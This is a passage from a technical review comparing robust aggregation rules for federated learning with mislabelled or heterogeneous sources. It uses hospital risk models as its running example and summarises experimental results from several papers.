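| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 13% | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| Huber-type, c = 1.345 | about 5% | about 2.45 | about 2.3 |
| Median | 38% | 2.47 | 2.32 |

The Huber-type rule protects against a corrupted source nearly as well as the median does, and when every source is clean it loses only about as much precision as the lighter trimmed mean. There is therefore little reason to use the median when the hospitals are similar and the standard errors are reliable.

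### Outliers with accurate records

Li and colleagues assume that all sources share the same true coefficients. They applied their method to 119 million flights by 29 American airlines, treating each airline as a source and predicting delays of 15 minutes or more. The plain average gave a coefficient of −0.01 for evening flights compared with morning flights, which means almost the same odds of delay. The Huber-type coefficient was 0.63, which means 88% higher odds for evening flights.

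A test at the 95% confidence level flagged five airlines as contaminated. One was Pacific Southwest Airlines, whose delays fell unusually fast over the years. Li and colleagues suggest that, if its data were sound, the fall may reflect scheduling changes after a 1987 hijacking and the airline's later merger into another. In that case, the rule reduced the influence of accurate records from an airline that was different from the others.

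Such a test would also flag at least one of ten clean, identical hospitals by chance 40% of the time. It is more likely to flag real differences between clean hospitals when the hospitals are larger, because it measures distance in standard errors. A true difference of 0.2 between one hospital's coefficient and the others' is about one standard error with 1,000 patients but nine with 100,000.

### Seven general hospitals and three specialist ones

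Suppose low-risk patients have a 5% risk of death at all ten hospitals. The log-odds ratio for high-risk patients is 2.5 at seven general hospitals but only 1.0 at three specialist hospitals, which treat these patients more successfully. High-risk patients therefore have a 39% risk at a general hospital and a 12.5% risk at a specialist one. All labels are accurate, the hospitals are equally large, and each has enough records to make sampling error negligible.

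The average coefficient is 2.05, and the median is 2.5. The median would still be 2.5 if the specialist hospitals had coefficients of 0 or −5, so their patients have almost no influence on the model. The trimmed mean is 2.13 if it drops one hospital at each end and 2.25 if it drops two. With the standard errors from the earlier example, Anscombe's rejection rule would discard the three specialist hospitals one after another.

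Which coefficient is best depends on the use of the model:

- For patients at a general hospital, the median is exactly right. Averaging gives them a risk of 29%, which is ten points too low.
- For patients at a specialist hospital, both are wrong. Averaging again predicts 29%, and the median predicts 39%, three times the true risk. Doctors might overtreat these patients, and an audit comparing actual with predicted deaths would make the hospitals look far better than they are.
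- For planning across all ten hospitals, averaging is better. Among 1,000 high-risk patients spread evenly over the hospitals, 311 will die. The average coefficient predicts 290 deaths and the median 391.

Anscombe made a similar point about farming and industry, where the quantity of interest is often the mean yield, and the median is not a substitute.

The median also puts all of the error on the 30% of high-risk patients who go to specialist hospitals, whereas averaging gives every high-risk patient a wrong prediction. The average size of the error is smaller with the median (8 percentage points, against 12), but averaging has the smaller squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily. Giving the model an input for specialist hospitals and a separate coefficient for their high-risk patients would correct the predictions for both groups, but the developer has to know about the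 difference to do this.

If the three hospitals had instead sent coefficients of 1.0 because they recorded many false deaths, 2.5 would be right for their patients too. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) that the server cannot tell a bad source from one with valuable specialised data.

### Digits that the model never learned

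Karimireddy and colleagues tested how differences between clean sources affect robust aggregation by training a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. They used 20 sources according to the main text, or 24 according to the appendix, and none was corrupted. Each digit had about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many as the rarest. In one version, every source had a similar mixture of digits. In the other, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the sources, so most sources held only one or two digits. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly.

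| Rule | Similar sources | Sources split by digit | Split by digit, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 95.59 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 97.34 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 98.75 |

With similar sources, the robust rules lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. When the sources differed, the two medians lowered it by 16 to 18 points and Krum by 8 or 9. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that these networks had learned only the two or three most common digits. Overall accuracy understates this failure because the test images were as unbalanced as the training images. The three most common digits made up about 87% of the test images, so a network could reach that accuracy without recognising any of the other seven.

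The same can happen in a risk model with an input that indicates whether a patient has a rare disease. Suppose only three of ten hospitals treat patients with the disease, and the server takes the median of the gradients. The other seven hospitals' gradients for the disease's coefficient are zero, so the median is zero too. If the coefficient starts at zero, it stays there, and the disease never affects the model's predictions, however many patients the three hospitals have.

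In later experiments without attackers, the loss of accuracy from robust aggregation varied widely. *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) also used handwritten digits, and most of its experiments had equal numbers of each digit overall. When the sources were similar, the error rate was 5.2% with averaging and 5.3% with the coordinate-wise median. When they were very different, the rates were 9.1% and 81%.

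*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and setting to create very different sources, but the median did much better than in the other paper. Across the runs with handwritten digits, the average error rate was 2.5% for averaging and 4.2% for the median. The two papers used different networks and training procedures, so it is unclear why the results differ so much. A developer therefore can't use a single measure of how different the sources are to predict how much error the median will add.

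Kritharakis and colleagues also tested the rules on pictures of clothing, with ten sources. When the sources differed mildly, averaging classified 88.8% of the pictures correctly and the median 88.4%. When they differed strongly, averaging scored 83%, a trimmed mean 80% and the median 77%. Krum, which uses only one source's update in each round, scored 20%. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best, was within about a percentage point of plain averaging in 17 of the 18 settings without attacks. But in Sturluson and colleagues' test with very different sources, Multi-Krum had an error rate of 41%.

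All these experiments measured the accuracy of image classification, not calibration.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy that adds little computation. Before aggregating, the server randomly shuffles the sources' updates, divides them into buckets of s updates each, and averages each bucket. It then applies the median or another robust rule to the bucket averages. This makes the inputs to the rule more alike, since the expected squared distance between two clean bucket averages is 1/s of that between two individual clean updates.

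In the example with seven general and three specialist hospitals, buckets of two produce five averages. In two thirds of shuffles, each specialist hospital shares a bucket with a general one, so three of the five averages are 1.75 and the median is 1.75. In the remaining third, two specialist hospitals share a bucket and the median is 2.5. The median's expected value is therefore 2.0, close to the true average of 2.05. When the server aggregates gradients over many rounds and reshuffles each time, the differences between shuffles largely even out. In one-round training, the model's coefficient would depend on a single shuffle.

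Bucketing reduces protection because one corrupted source contaminates its entire bucket. With buckets of s sources, the share of contaminated inputs can be up to s times as high. If three of ten otherwise similar hospitals have reversed labels, the ordinary median is still 2.41. With buckets of two, two thirds of shuffles put the three reversed hospitals in different buckets, which contaminates three of the five. Each contaminated bucket averages about zero, so the median is also about zero. Ten hospitals can safely include up to four reversed hospitals without bucketing, but only two with buckets of two.

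In the digit experiment, using buckets of two recovered most of the accuracy lost with the medians, but less than half of the accuracy lost with Krum.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping lost no measurable accuracy in the digit experiment, even without bucketing. The server starts from a guess at the average, such as the previous round's result, and subtracts it from each source's update. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius to that radius, then adds the average of the differences to the guess. If no difference exceeds the radius, the final result is exactly the plain average.

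Centred clipping of a single coefficient is the same as Huber-type aggregation with a fixed cap, rather than one based on standard errors, if the server repeats these steps until the result stops changing. With a radius of 2, it returns the true average of 2.05 for the seven general and three specialist hospitals. In the original ten-hospital example, one reversed hospital lowers the estimate from 2.54 to 2.32 at the same radius, compared with 2.03 for plain averaging and 2.51 for the median. A smaller radius would protect better against the reversed hospital, but a radius below about 1 would also reduce the influence of the specialist hospitals.

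The right clipping radius depends on how much honest sources differ, which the server doesn't know in advance. Karimireddy and colleagues used one simple formula throughout and found it worked well, but left designing a radius that adjusts itself as an open problem. The proof they cite for centred clipping without bucketing covers only cases where at most one source in ten is corrupted.

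## When plain averaging withstands corrupted labels better

The guarantees for medians and trimmed means hold even if a corrupted source sends arbitrary values. A hospital with a reversed outcome column is less dangerous because it still sends the gradient computed from its records, and wrong labels can move that gradient only a limited distance. If the hospitals with correct labels differ a lot from one another, plain averaging may therefore cause less error than a rule that discounts unusual hospitals.

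### How far wrong labels can move a gradient

In logistic regression, changing a record's label from 0 to 1 shifts its gradient by that record's inputs, whatever the current coefficients are. So in the ten-hospital example, the reversed hospital's average gradient differs from the others' by 0.55 for the intercept and 0.10 for the high-risk coefficient throughout training, a distance of 0.56.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two categories. However many labels are wrong, the corrupted source's gradient lies within a fixed distance, A, of the honest sources' average. A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input vector at any source, where K is the number of categories. The proof requires non-negative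 inputs, which a developer can ensure by shifting them. For neural networks, the evidence that A stays limited comes from measurements.

The limit applies to gradients but not to fitted coefficients. A hospital that recorded every patient as a survivor would send a gradient of ordinary size, but in one-round training its fitted intercept would be minus infinity. The limit also requires correct inputs, because a hospital that exported a blood test in the wrong unit could send a far larger gradient.

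Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, also find that wrong data are a weaker threat than arbitrary messages. They studied how much a trained model can change when one honest record changes, because models that depend heavily on single records tend to do worse on new data. A source that can send anything may use the other sources' messages to adapt its own to that change, while a source with wrong data has its records fixed before training starts. When four sources in ten are corrupted, the added instability is of order 0.67 with wrong data and at least 1.41 with arbitrary messages, leaving out constants. These results concern a robust rule, so they don't show that averaging is safe.

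### The error that remains after training

Peng and colleagues' comparison also uses the corrupted share of sources, δ, and the spread among honest sources, ξ. The spread is the largest distance between one honest source's gradient and the average of all honest sources' gradients.

Plain averaging gives the honest average a weight of 1 − δ and the corrupted gradient a weight of δ, so the result differs from the honest average by at most δA. Training stops when the combined gradient is zero, but the honest gradient can still be as large as δA at that point. Peng and colleagues measure error by the square of the honest gradient, so plain averaging leaves an error of order δ²A². A robust rule differs from the honest average by at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and on δ, so it leaves an error of order ρ²ξ². More rounds of training do not remove either error.

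They also prove that no rule that ignores the sources' identities can guarantee an error below δ² min(A², ξ²)/8. The proof again uses two cases that look the same to the server. If one hospital's records differ from those of the other nine, that hospital may have wrong labels, or it may be honest while one of the nine has wrong labels. The honest averages in the two cases differ by δ min(A, ξ), so the server's answer must be off by at least half that in one of them.

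When A is about as large as ξ, the mean's error has the same order as this lower limit, so the mean is order-optimal, meaning that no rule can have a better guarantee by more than a constant factor. The table compares the rules in this situation. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average until it has removed as many updates as there are corrupted sources. The last column includes the constants from the proofs, assuming that one source in ten is corrupted, A equals ξ and the model has at least nine coefficients.

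| Rule | Order of the lasting error | Proven bound, as a multiple of ξ² |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 19 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 36 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 1.2 |
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.15 |
| Lower limit for any rule | δ²ξ² | 0.00125 |

The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and FABA grow without limit as δ approaches one half and one third respectively, while the mean's does not. But a rule with a larger upper bound may still have a smaller error. The bounds for the robust rules allow for arbitrary messages, so they don't use the limit A. For small δ, the trimmed mean and FABA also match the lower bound in order. The constants matter too, since the mean's upper bound is 120 times the lower bound. The theory therefore shows that averaging is a reasonable choice when A and ξ are similar, but the evidence that it is better than robust rules has to come from experiments.

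Peng and colleagues prove that in softmax regression, A is at most of the same order as ξ if each honest source holds one category that no other honest source has, and inputs are of similar size everywhere. With nine honest sources and ten categories, their formulas would still allow A to be about eight times ξ, but the two values were close when they measured them in this setting.

### Experiments with one corrupted source in ten

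Peng and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10). They divided the images among ten sources at random, moderately unevenly, or with one category per source. One source had flipped labels. In one version, each label b became 9 − b, so a 2 became a 7. In another, each label became the category to which the current model gave the lowest probability.

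In softmax regression on the digits, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules when the sources were similar. With a moderately uneven split, the most accurate rules were FABA and LFighter, which groups the sources' gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one. The mean was the most accurate rule only when each source held a single digit. Even then, every rule was much less accurate than averaging without flipped labels. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the corrupted source held the only training images of its digit.

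The differences were smaller for neural networks. When the sources were similar, nearly all the rules came close to the result without flipped labels. In the moderately uneven split of the photographs, the mean, FABA and LFighter did best. When each source held only one category, the mean was again the most accurate, and the trimmed mean failed. The mean generally remained the most accurate in this split when two or three sources were corrupted.

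Another experiment with a small neural network on the digits varied both the split and the share of labels that the corrupted source flipped. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent. A smaller β means a more uneven split.

| β | Labels flipped at one source | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
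| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

In the most uneven split, the mean stayed ahead because the robust rules had already lost 3 to 14 percentage points with correct labels, as the previous section described. The mean lost 9.5 points when every label at one source was flipped, at least as much as any other rule, so it was no more resistant to the flipped labels.

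The results at β = 0.1 are more relevant to a hospital with a reversed column. There, the mean was 11 points less accurate than FABA when all of one source's labels were flipped, but it was the most accurate rule when 40% were flipped.

### Networks without a central server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the theory to networks in which each source keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it only with its neighbours. The error of a weighted average depends on the corrupted share of the whole network. The error of a robust rule depends on the corrupted share around the worst-placed honest source. If honest sources differ strongly, averaging can do better under any of three conditions:

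- The corrupted share of the whole network is smaller than the largest corrupted share around any honest source.
- The honest sources would be disconnected from one another without the corrupted ones.
- The honest sources have few links to one another, and the corrupted share around some of them is high.

Suppose ten hospitals form a chain and one in the middle has wrong labels. Its neighbour combines three models, one of which comes from the corrupted hospital. If the neighbour ignores that model, it also loses everything learned by the hospitals beyond the corrupted one. Averaging keeps this information, because the corrupted hospital still combines and passes on models correctly.

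The experiments again used ten sources, one with flipped labels. When each source held different categories, averaging was most accurate in a chain and in a fan-shaped network where the corrupted source was linked to all the others. But when the sources were similar, robust rules such as IOS, a relative of FABA, did better in the fan-shaped network. In a two-cluster network, FABA and IOS were best under a moderately uneven split. The corrupted share in that network was a tenth overall and at most a ninth around any honest source, so averaging had only a small advantage in theory.

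These conditions do not arise in a consortium with a central server, which receives every hospital's update directly.

### Earlier findings and opposing results

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that plain averaging could withstand poisoned data in very large systems. They simulated federated learning with up to 34,000 clients. When 0.1% of clients had poisoned data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. On handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% according to the paper's introduction, but by about five points according to its results section. The server used only a few clients in each round, so many rounds included no corrupted client.

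Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that each held many people's records. Wrong data had no effect on plain averaging, even when the corrupted records were concentrated in a few organisations. But only a very small share of people supplied wrong data, because the researchers based their limits on how difficult and expensive an attack would be. Those limits do not apply to accidents, such as a faulty export, which can corrupt all of a hospital's labels at once. If this happened to one hospital in ten, the corrupted share would be 100 times the 0.1% in their main tests. Limiting how many records each client contributes, as they suggest, would still help if the corrupted hospital were large.

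In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) argue that defending against arbitrary messages is justified even if only the data can be wrong. They prove that a trimmed mean of gradients that each source has smoothed over recent rounds achieves the best possible order of error. Their result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' because they let a corrupted source have any data, including false inputs, so A has no limit. They also show that when sources differ strongly, a given share of wrong records does more harm if it fills whole sources than if it is spread evenly across all sources.

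Papers on defences still treat averaging as the weak option. According to *AntiFLipper* (2025), averaging "suffers significant accuracy degradation under targeted label-flipping", in which an attacker changes one chosen category into another. But both *AntiFLipper* and *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software library for testing robust rules, acknowledge that robust rules do worse when sources differ. AntiFLipper's defence uses the accuracy that each source reports for the shared model on its own records. This could work well for accidental errors, since a hospital with a reversed outcome column would honestly report very low accuracy.

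### What this means for hospitals

A hospital's patients rarely all have the same outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome, at most two honest hospitals could meet the condition in Peng and colleagues' proof, one with only deaths and one with only survivors. A and ξ can still be similar in a risk model if the label errors are mild and the hospitals differ enough.

The example with seven general and three specialist hospitals shows when this can happen. Suppose one general hospital has corrupted labels. The difference between the uncorrupted general and specialist hospitals makes ξ about 0.13. If the corrupted hospital's labels are reversed, A is 0.62, about five times as large as ξ. If its labels instead have the average flip rates of the German sepsis codes, and so miss about two thirds of its deaths, A is about the same as ξ.

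The table shows the predicted risks for low-risk and high-risk patients when the server combines gradients. The target is the risk across the nine honest hospitals.

| Rule | Reversed labels at one hospital | Two thirds of deaths missed at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5.0% and 30.2% | 5.0% and 30.2% |
| Average | 14.0% and 33.3% | 4.7% and 28.5% |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 5.0% and 32.4% | 4.9% and 29.2% |
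| Median | 5.0% and 39.1% | 5.0% and 39.1% |

When the hospital misses deaths, averaging is far better than the median, which ignores the specialist hospitals. The trimmed mean is slightly better still. When the labels are reversed, averaging almost triples the predicted risk of low-risk patients, and the trimmed mean is clearly the best choice. A consortium that expects at most one bad hospital would have little reason to prefer plain averaging in either case.

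With reversed labels, the average and the median are almost equally wrong by Peng and colleagues' measure, the length of the honest gradient, which is 0.062 for the average and 0.063 for the median. But the average mainly harms low-risk patients, while the median harms only high-risk ones. A bound on the gradient limits the error in the average predicted risk, because the intercept's entry is the average predicted risk minus the observed death rate. It limits errors for small groups much less. If 1% of patients have a rare condition and the model overestimates their risk by 40 percentage points, they add only 0.004 to any entry of the gradient.

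## Weighting sources by comparison with trusted data

A server that uses medians or trimmed means can assess a hospital only by its distance from the others, so a specialist hospital with accurate labels may look like one with bad labels. With a reference set, a small set of records whose labels have been checked, the server can also compare each source with trusted data and give less weight to those that disagree. Ideally, these records come from the kind of patients who will receive the predictions.

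### Discrepancy

Konstantinov and Lampert measure disagreement by what they call the discrepancy. They consider every model in a chosen family, such as all logistic regressions on the same inputs, and compare each model's average loss on the source with its average loss on the reference set. The discrepancy is the largest difference:

d = max over models h of |loss of h on the source − loss of h on the reference set|

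If d is small, every model does about equally well on both datasets, so training on the source can do little harm.

For yes-or-no predictions, the server can find the maximum by ordinary training. It flips the source's labels, combines the source with the reference set so that each has the same total weight, and trains a classifier on the combined data. The discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the flipped source and the reference set. In the ten-hospital example, flipping the reversed hospital's labels makes them correct. The best classifier then predicts survival for everyone and is wrong for 22.5% of patients in each dataset, so the discrepancy is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. For an accurate hospital, the discrepancy is close to zero.

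Hospitals can keep their records private. If the server is allowed to share the reference set, each hospital computes its own discrepancy and returns one number. Otherwise, the server can find the discrepancy through a series of gradient requests.

### From a bound to weights

Each source i receives a weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and the server minimizes the weighted average of the sources' losses. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's loss on the target population is at most

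best possible loss + 2 Σ w_i d_i + 6M √(ln(4/δ)/2) × √(Σ w_i²/n_i) + a complexity term

where n_i is the number of records at source i and M is the largest possible loss. The complexity term depends on how well the model family can fit random labels. It is about the same for all sources, so they ignore it when choosing weights.

For any model, the weighted loss differs from the target loss by at most Σ w_i d_i. The discrepancy term is twice this sum because the proof applies the inequality once to the fitted model and once to the best one. The square-root term is sampling error. With ten hospitals of 1,000 patients each, √(Σ w_i²/n_i) is 0.010 for equal weights and 0.032 if one hospital has all the weight. The bound needs a loss with an upper limit, so it covers the Brier score, but it covers log loss only if the developer keeps predictions away from 0 and 1.

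The server then chooses the weights that minimize

Σ w_i d_i + λ √(Σ w_i²/n_i)

When λ is very large, only the second term matters and each source's weight is proportional to its number of records, which is the same as pooling all the data. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference set, which is the reference set itself if it counts as a source.

In the ten-hospital example, the reversed hospital gets no weight when λ is below about 52. Its weight is 5% at λ = 100 and approaches 10% as λ grows. The bound corresponds to λ = 4.4 at 95% confidence with a loss between 0 and 1. Konstantinov and Lampert instead choose λ by cross-validation, keeping the value whose model best predicts reference records left out of training.

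### Product reviews

In their first experiments, a linear model classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For each of 957 products, the reference set was 100 reviews of that product, and the other 956 products supplied 100 reviews each.

| Method | Average classification error |
|---|---|
| Weighting by discrepancy | 0.289 |
| Pooling after standardising inputs at each source | 0.298 |
| Reference set only | 0.301 |
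| Pooling | 0.312 |
| Median of predicted probabilities | 0.325 |
| Geometric median of coefficients | 0.329 |
| Coordinate-wise median of coefficients | 0.329 |
| Robust loss (Pregibon's) | 0.353 |

The sources differed because people praise a novel and a USB drive in different words, not because anyone had planted errors in the reviews. Pooling did worse than using 100 relevant reviews alone, and the medians did worse still. Weighting did best, but the 95,600 extra reviews reduced the error by only 1.2 percentage points compared with the reference set.

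In a smaller test, the target was a book and the ten other sources were a mix of books and unrelated products. Weighting the sources beat both pooling them and using the reference set alone for every mix. The geometric median and the median of probabilities did reasonably well until more than half of the sources were unrelated products.

### Animal images

In the second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 30,000 animal photographs into 60 groups of 500 and used one group as the reference set. They trained linear models to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. They deliberately corrupted between 0 and 59 of the other groups in six ways. Two changed the labels, either setting them all to 1 or shuffling them within the group. The other four scrambled the inputs, blurred the images, added dead pixels or swapped colour channels.

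The table counts the comparisons in which weighting was clearly better than another method. There were 85 comparisons without corruption and 510 at each of the other corruption levels.

| Method compared with weighting | 0 corrupted | 10 corrupted | 20 corrupted | 30 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0 | 115 | 267 | 370 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | 179 | 390 | 432 |
| Geometric median | 8 | 32 | 110 | 338 |
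| Median of predicted probabilities | 9 | 47 | 172 | 336 |
| Robust loss | 55 | 308 | 361 | 416 |
| Reference set only | 84 | 505 | 497 | 487 |

With 10 or 20 corrupted sources, weighting beat the coordinate-wise median more often than it beat pooling. The coordinate-wise median therefore seems to have performed worse than pooling, even though well under half of the sources were corrupted. This evidence is indirect, because the counts come only from comparisons with weighting. The geometric median performed much better until the corrupted sources became a majority, at 30 of 59.

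The results depended heavily on the type of label error. With 10 sources recording every label as 1, weighting beat pooling for 61 of the 85 attributes, the coordinate-wise median for 50 and the geometric median for 4. With 10 sources of shuffled labels, the counts were 4, 32 and 3. Shuffled labels pull all predictions towards the average, which often leaves them on the same side of 50%. Labels that are all 1 push every prediction up, so if a third of the records have them, an image with a true probability above 25% has a pooled probability above 50%.

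When no source was corrupted, weighting tied with pooling on all 85 attributes. The geometric median was clearly worse than weighting on 8 attributes, and the coordinate-wise median was clearly worse on 14. A difference counted as clear only if it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations over 100 runs, so a small but consistent loss would have counted as a tie.

The robust loss was clearly worse on 55 attributes even with clean data, so label errors can't fully explain its poor results. Konstantinov and Lampert again blame the loss's lack of convexity.

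Weighting rarely helped when only 20% of the records at each corrupted source were corrupted. It clearly beat pooling in at most 2 of 510 comparisons, however many sources were affected. The experiments did not include reversed labels or measure calibration.

### Trusted data in federated training

A federated server can test each hospital's model on the reference set instead of computing the discrepancy. In the ten-hospital example, the model from a hospital with accurate labels has an average log loss of 0.44 on correct labels, and the model from the hospital with reversed labels has 1.80. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) split the sources into low-loss and high-loss groups in every round and average only the low-loss models.

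With labels flipped at five of ten sources, the method's accuracy on small photographs fell from 67.0% to 64.9%, while averaging fell from 67.3% to 31.8% and the median from 66.4% to 33.2%. With clean labels, the method was within 0.4 percentage points of averaging on all three image datasets. However, it always forms two groups, so it discards some models even when every source is clean. This loses little accuracy if the sources are alike, as they were in these tests, but it could exclude a specialist hospital in every round. The trusted set was also large, with 4,000 to 5,000 images, about as many as each source had.

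*FLTrust* (2020) needs far fewer trusted records because it uses them only to estimate the direction of the model update. In each round, the server computes its own update from the reference set. A source's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. At the start of training, when all predicted risks are 50%, the reversed hospital's gradient points exactly opposite to the accurate hospitals' gradients, so its trust score is zero.

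One test used logistic regression to recognise six activities, such as walking or sitting, from the phone sensors of 30 people, with a reference set of 100 records. With correct labels, the error rate was 3% for averaging, 4% for FLTrust and 5% for the median. When six people's labels were flipped, it rose to 17% for averaging but stayed at 4% for FLTrust and 5% for the median. On handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood the standard attacks with up to 90% of the sources corrupted, which no rule that relies on the sources alone could guarantee. A model trained only on the 100 reference digits had an error rate of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust, so the sources' data were still needed.

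For a risk model, the rescaling is a weakness. Each hospital's update is rescaled to the length of the server's update, so training stops when the reference set's gradient is zero, even if the hospitals' gradients are not. Suppose the model has only an intercept and starts at a risk of 50%. If, by chance, 27 of the 100 reference patients died, training stops at 27%, although the death rate across the hospitals with accurate labels is 22.5%.

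### One hospital choosing its partners

A hospital that trusts its own labels can use them to check which partners' data help. *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2021) describes such a check, which works for logistic regression. The hospital divides its records into three parts. For each partner, it fits a model to the partner's records and two of the parts, then measures the log loss on the third. It repeats this for each part and compares the average loss with the average for a model fitted without the partner. If the partner raises the loss by more than a small margin, the hospital leaves it out. Otherwise, it adds the partner's records to the pool. It then uses its own data to correct the pooled coefficients. *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (2025) uses the same check for a different kind of model.

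In *Model Linkage Selection for Cooperative Learning*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure in which a hospital adds partners one at a time. For each candidate, the hospital calculates how probable its own labels are under a model informed by the candidate's data. If the best candidate raises that probability, the hospital joins with it, treats the pair as one source and searches again, stopping when no further partner helps. The other hospitals share only their coefficient estimates. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough records per source, the procedure finds all the suitable partners and no others.

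They tested it on breast-cancer data with nine inputs, divided at random among ten sources, and flipped every label at the tenth. With 25 records per source, using the first source alone gave 84.4% accuracy on the test cases, and using the selected group gave 92.8%. Combining the first source with only the tenth gave 50.0%, as theory predicts when half of the labels are reversed. The test did not include the simpler rules of pooling all ten sources or taking a median, so it shows only that selection is better than using the first source alone.

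Selection can also be too cautious. In a test on survival times in kidney cancer, the procedure combined a small sample with data on a related tumour in 65% of runs. The mean squared error was 1.74 without the extra data, 1.69 with selection and 1.66 when the two were always combined. The method also requires the first hospital's labels to be right. If they were reversed, the procedure would exclude all nine accurate hospitals as unhelpful.

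### Learning without a reference set

If nobody has trusted records, the server can compare the sources with one another. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that calculates the discrepancy between every pair of sources, keeps each source that lies within a set threshold of at least half of the others, and pools the records of the sources it keeps. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, any source that passes must be close to at least one accurate source, so including it can do only limited harm.

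The error above the best possible is typically of nearly the same order as for the trimmed mean of gradients, apart from logarithmic factors, but the server doesn't need to know the corrupted share α. If every source is clean, the error shrinks as fast as with plain pooling. However, all accurate sources must draw their records from the same population.

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that this requires records to be grouped by source. If a developer merges all records without tracking their source, then in some cases the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of at least 5%, even though a perfect model exists. For α = 0.1 that is an error of 1.4%, and no amount of data removes it. This holds for every method that works on the merged records, including those with a robust loss. They further prove that adding sources cannot replace adding records per source when the corrupted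 share stays the same.

The thresholds are too cautious for practical use. For ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each, the sampling term alone sets the threshold near 0.35 at 95% confidence. This would exclude the hospital with reversed labels, which has a discrepancy of 0.55. But excluding a hospital that fails to record two thirds of its deaths would require more than 5,000 patients per hospital.

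In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) accept this criticism of the earlier method and replace the fixed threshold with a ranking. They score each source by its distance from the others and keep a chosen share with the lowest scores, so a server that keeps nine sources in ten discards one even when all ten are clean. FLEA also measures whether a source could make the model unfair to a group of people.

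### Leaving one hospital out

A simpler check is to train a model on nine hospitals and test it on the tenth. When the tenth is the hospital with reversed labels, the model predicts 225 deaths but the hospital's records show 775, and the model's AUC on those records is 0.25. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the model usually assigns higher risk to patients recorded as survivors than to patients recorded as dead, which real differences between hospitals would hardly ever cause.

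When an accurate hospital is left out, the nine training hospitals include the reversed one. The model then predicts 286 deaths where 225 occurred, so every accurate hospital appears to have fewer deaths than expected. This pattern is easy to interpret when only one hospital is bad. If several were bad, the accurate hospitals would look worse and the bad ones better, so a developer should repeat the check after removing the worst hospital.

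Calibration at each site is less conclusive when the errors are one-sided. In the example with seven general and three specialist hospitals, a model trained at accurate general hospitals predicts 220 deaths per 1,000 patients, but a specialist hospital records 88 and a general hospital that misses two thirds of its deaths records 76. The low-risk patients help distinguish the two, since the specialist hospital records the expected 25 deaths among them and the general hospital only about 9. But a hospital whose patients are healthier in every group would look the same as one that misses deaths.

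### What a reference set costs

*FLTrust* suggests that a company could ask employees to label 100 examples at little cost. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which uses 1,000 clean images to protect an image classifier, also describes a reference set as inexpensive when the provider already has clean training data. Neither argument applies easily to medicine, where trained clinicians may have to read each chart. *GuardFed* (2025) computes trust scores from synthetic records instead, but somebody still has to make sure that the synthetic outcomes reflect the correct risks.

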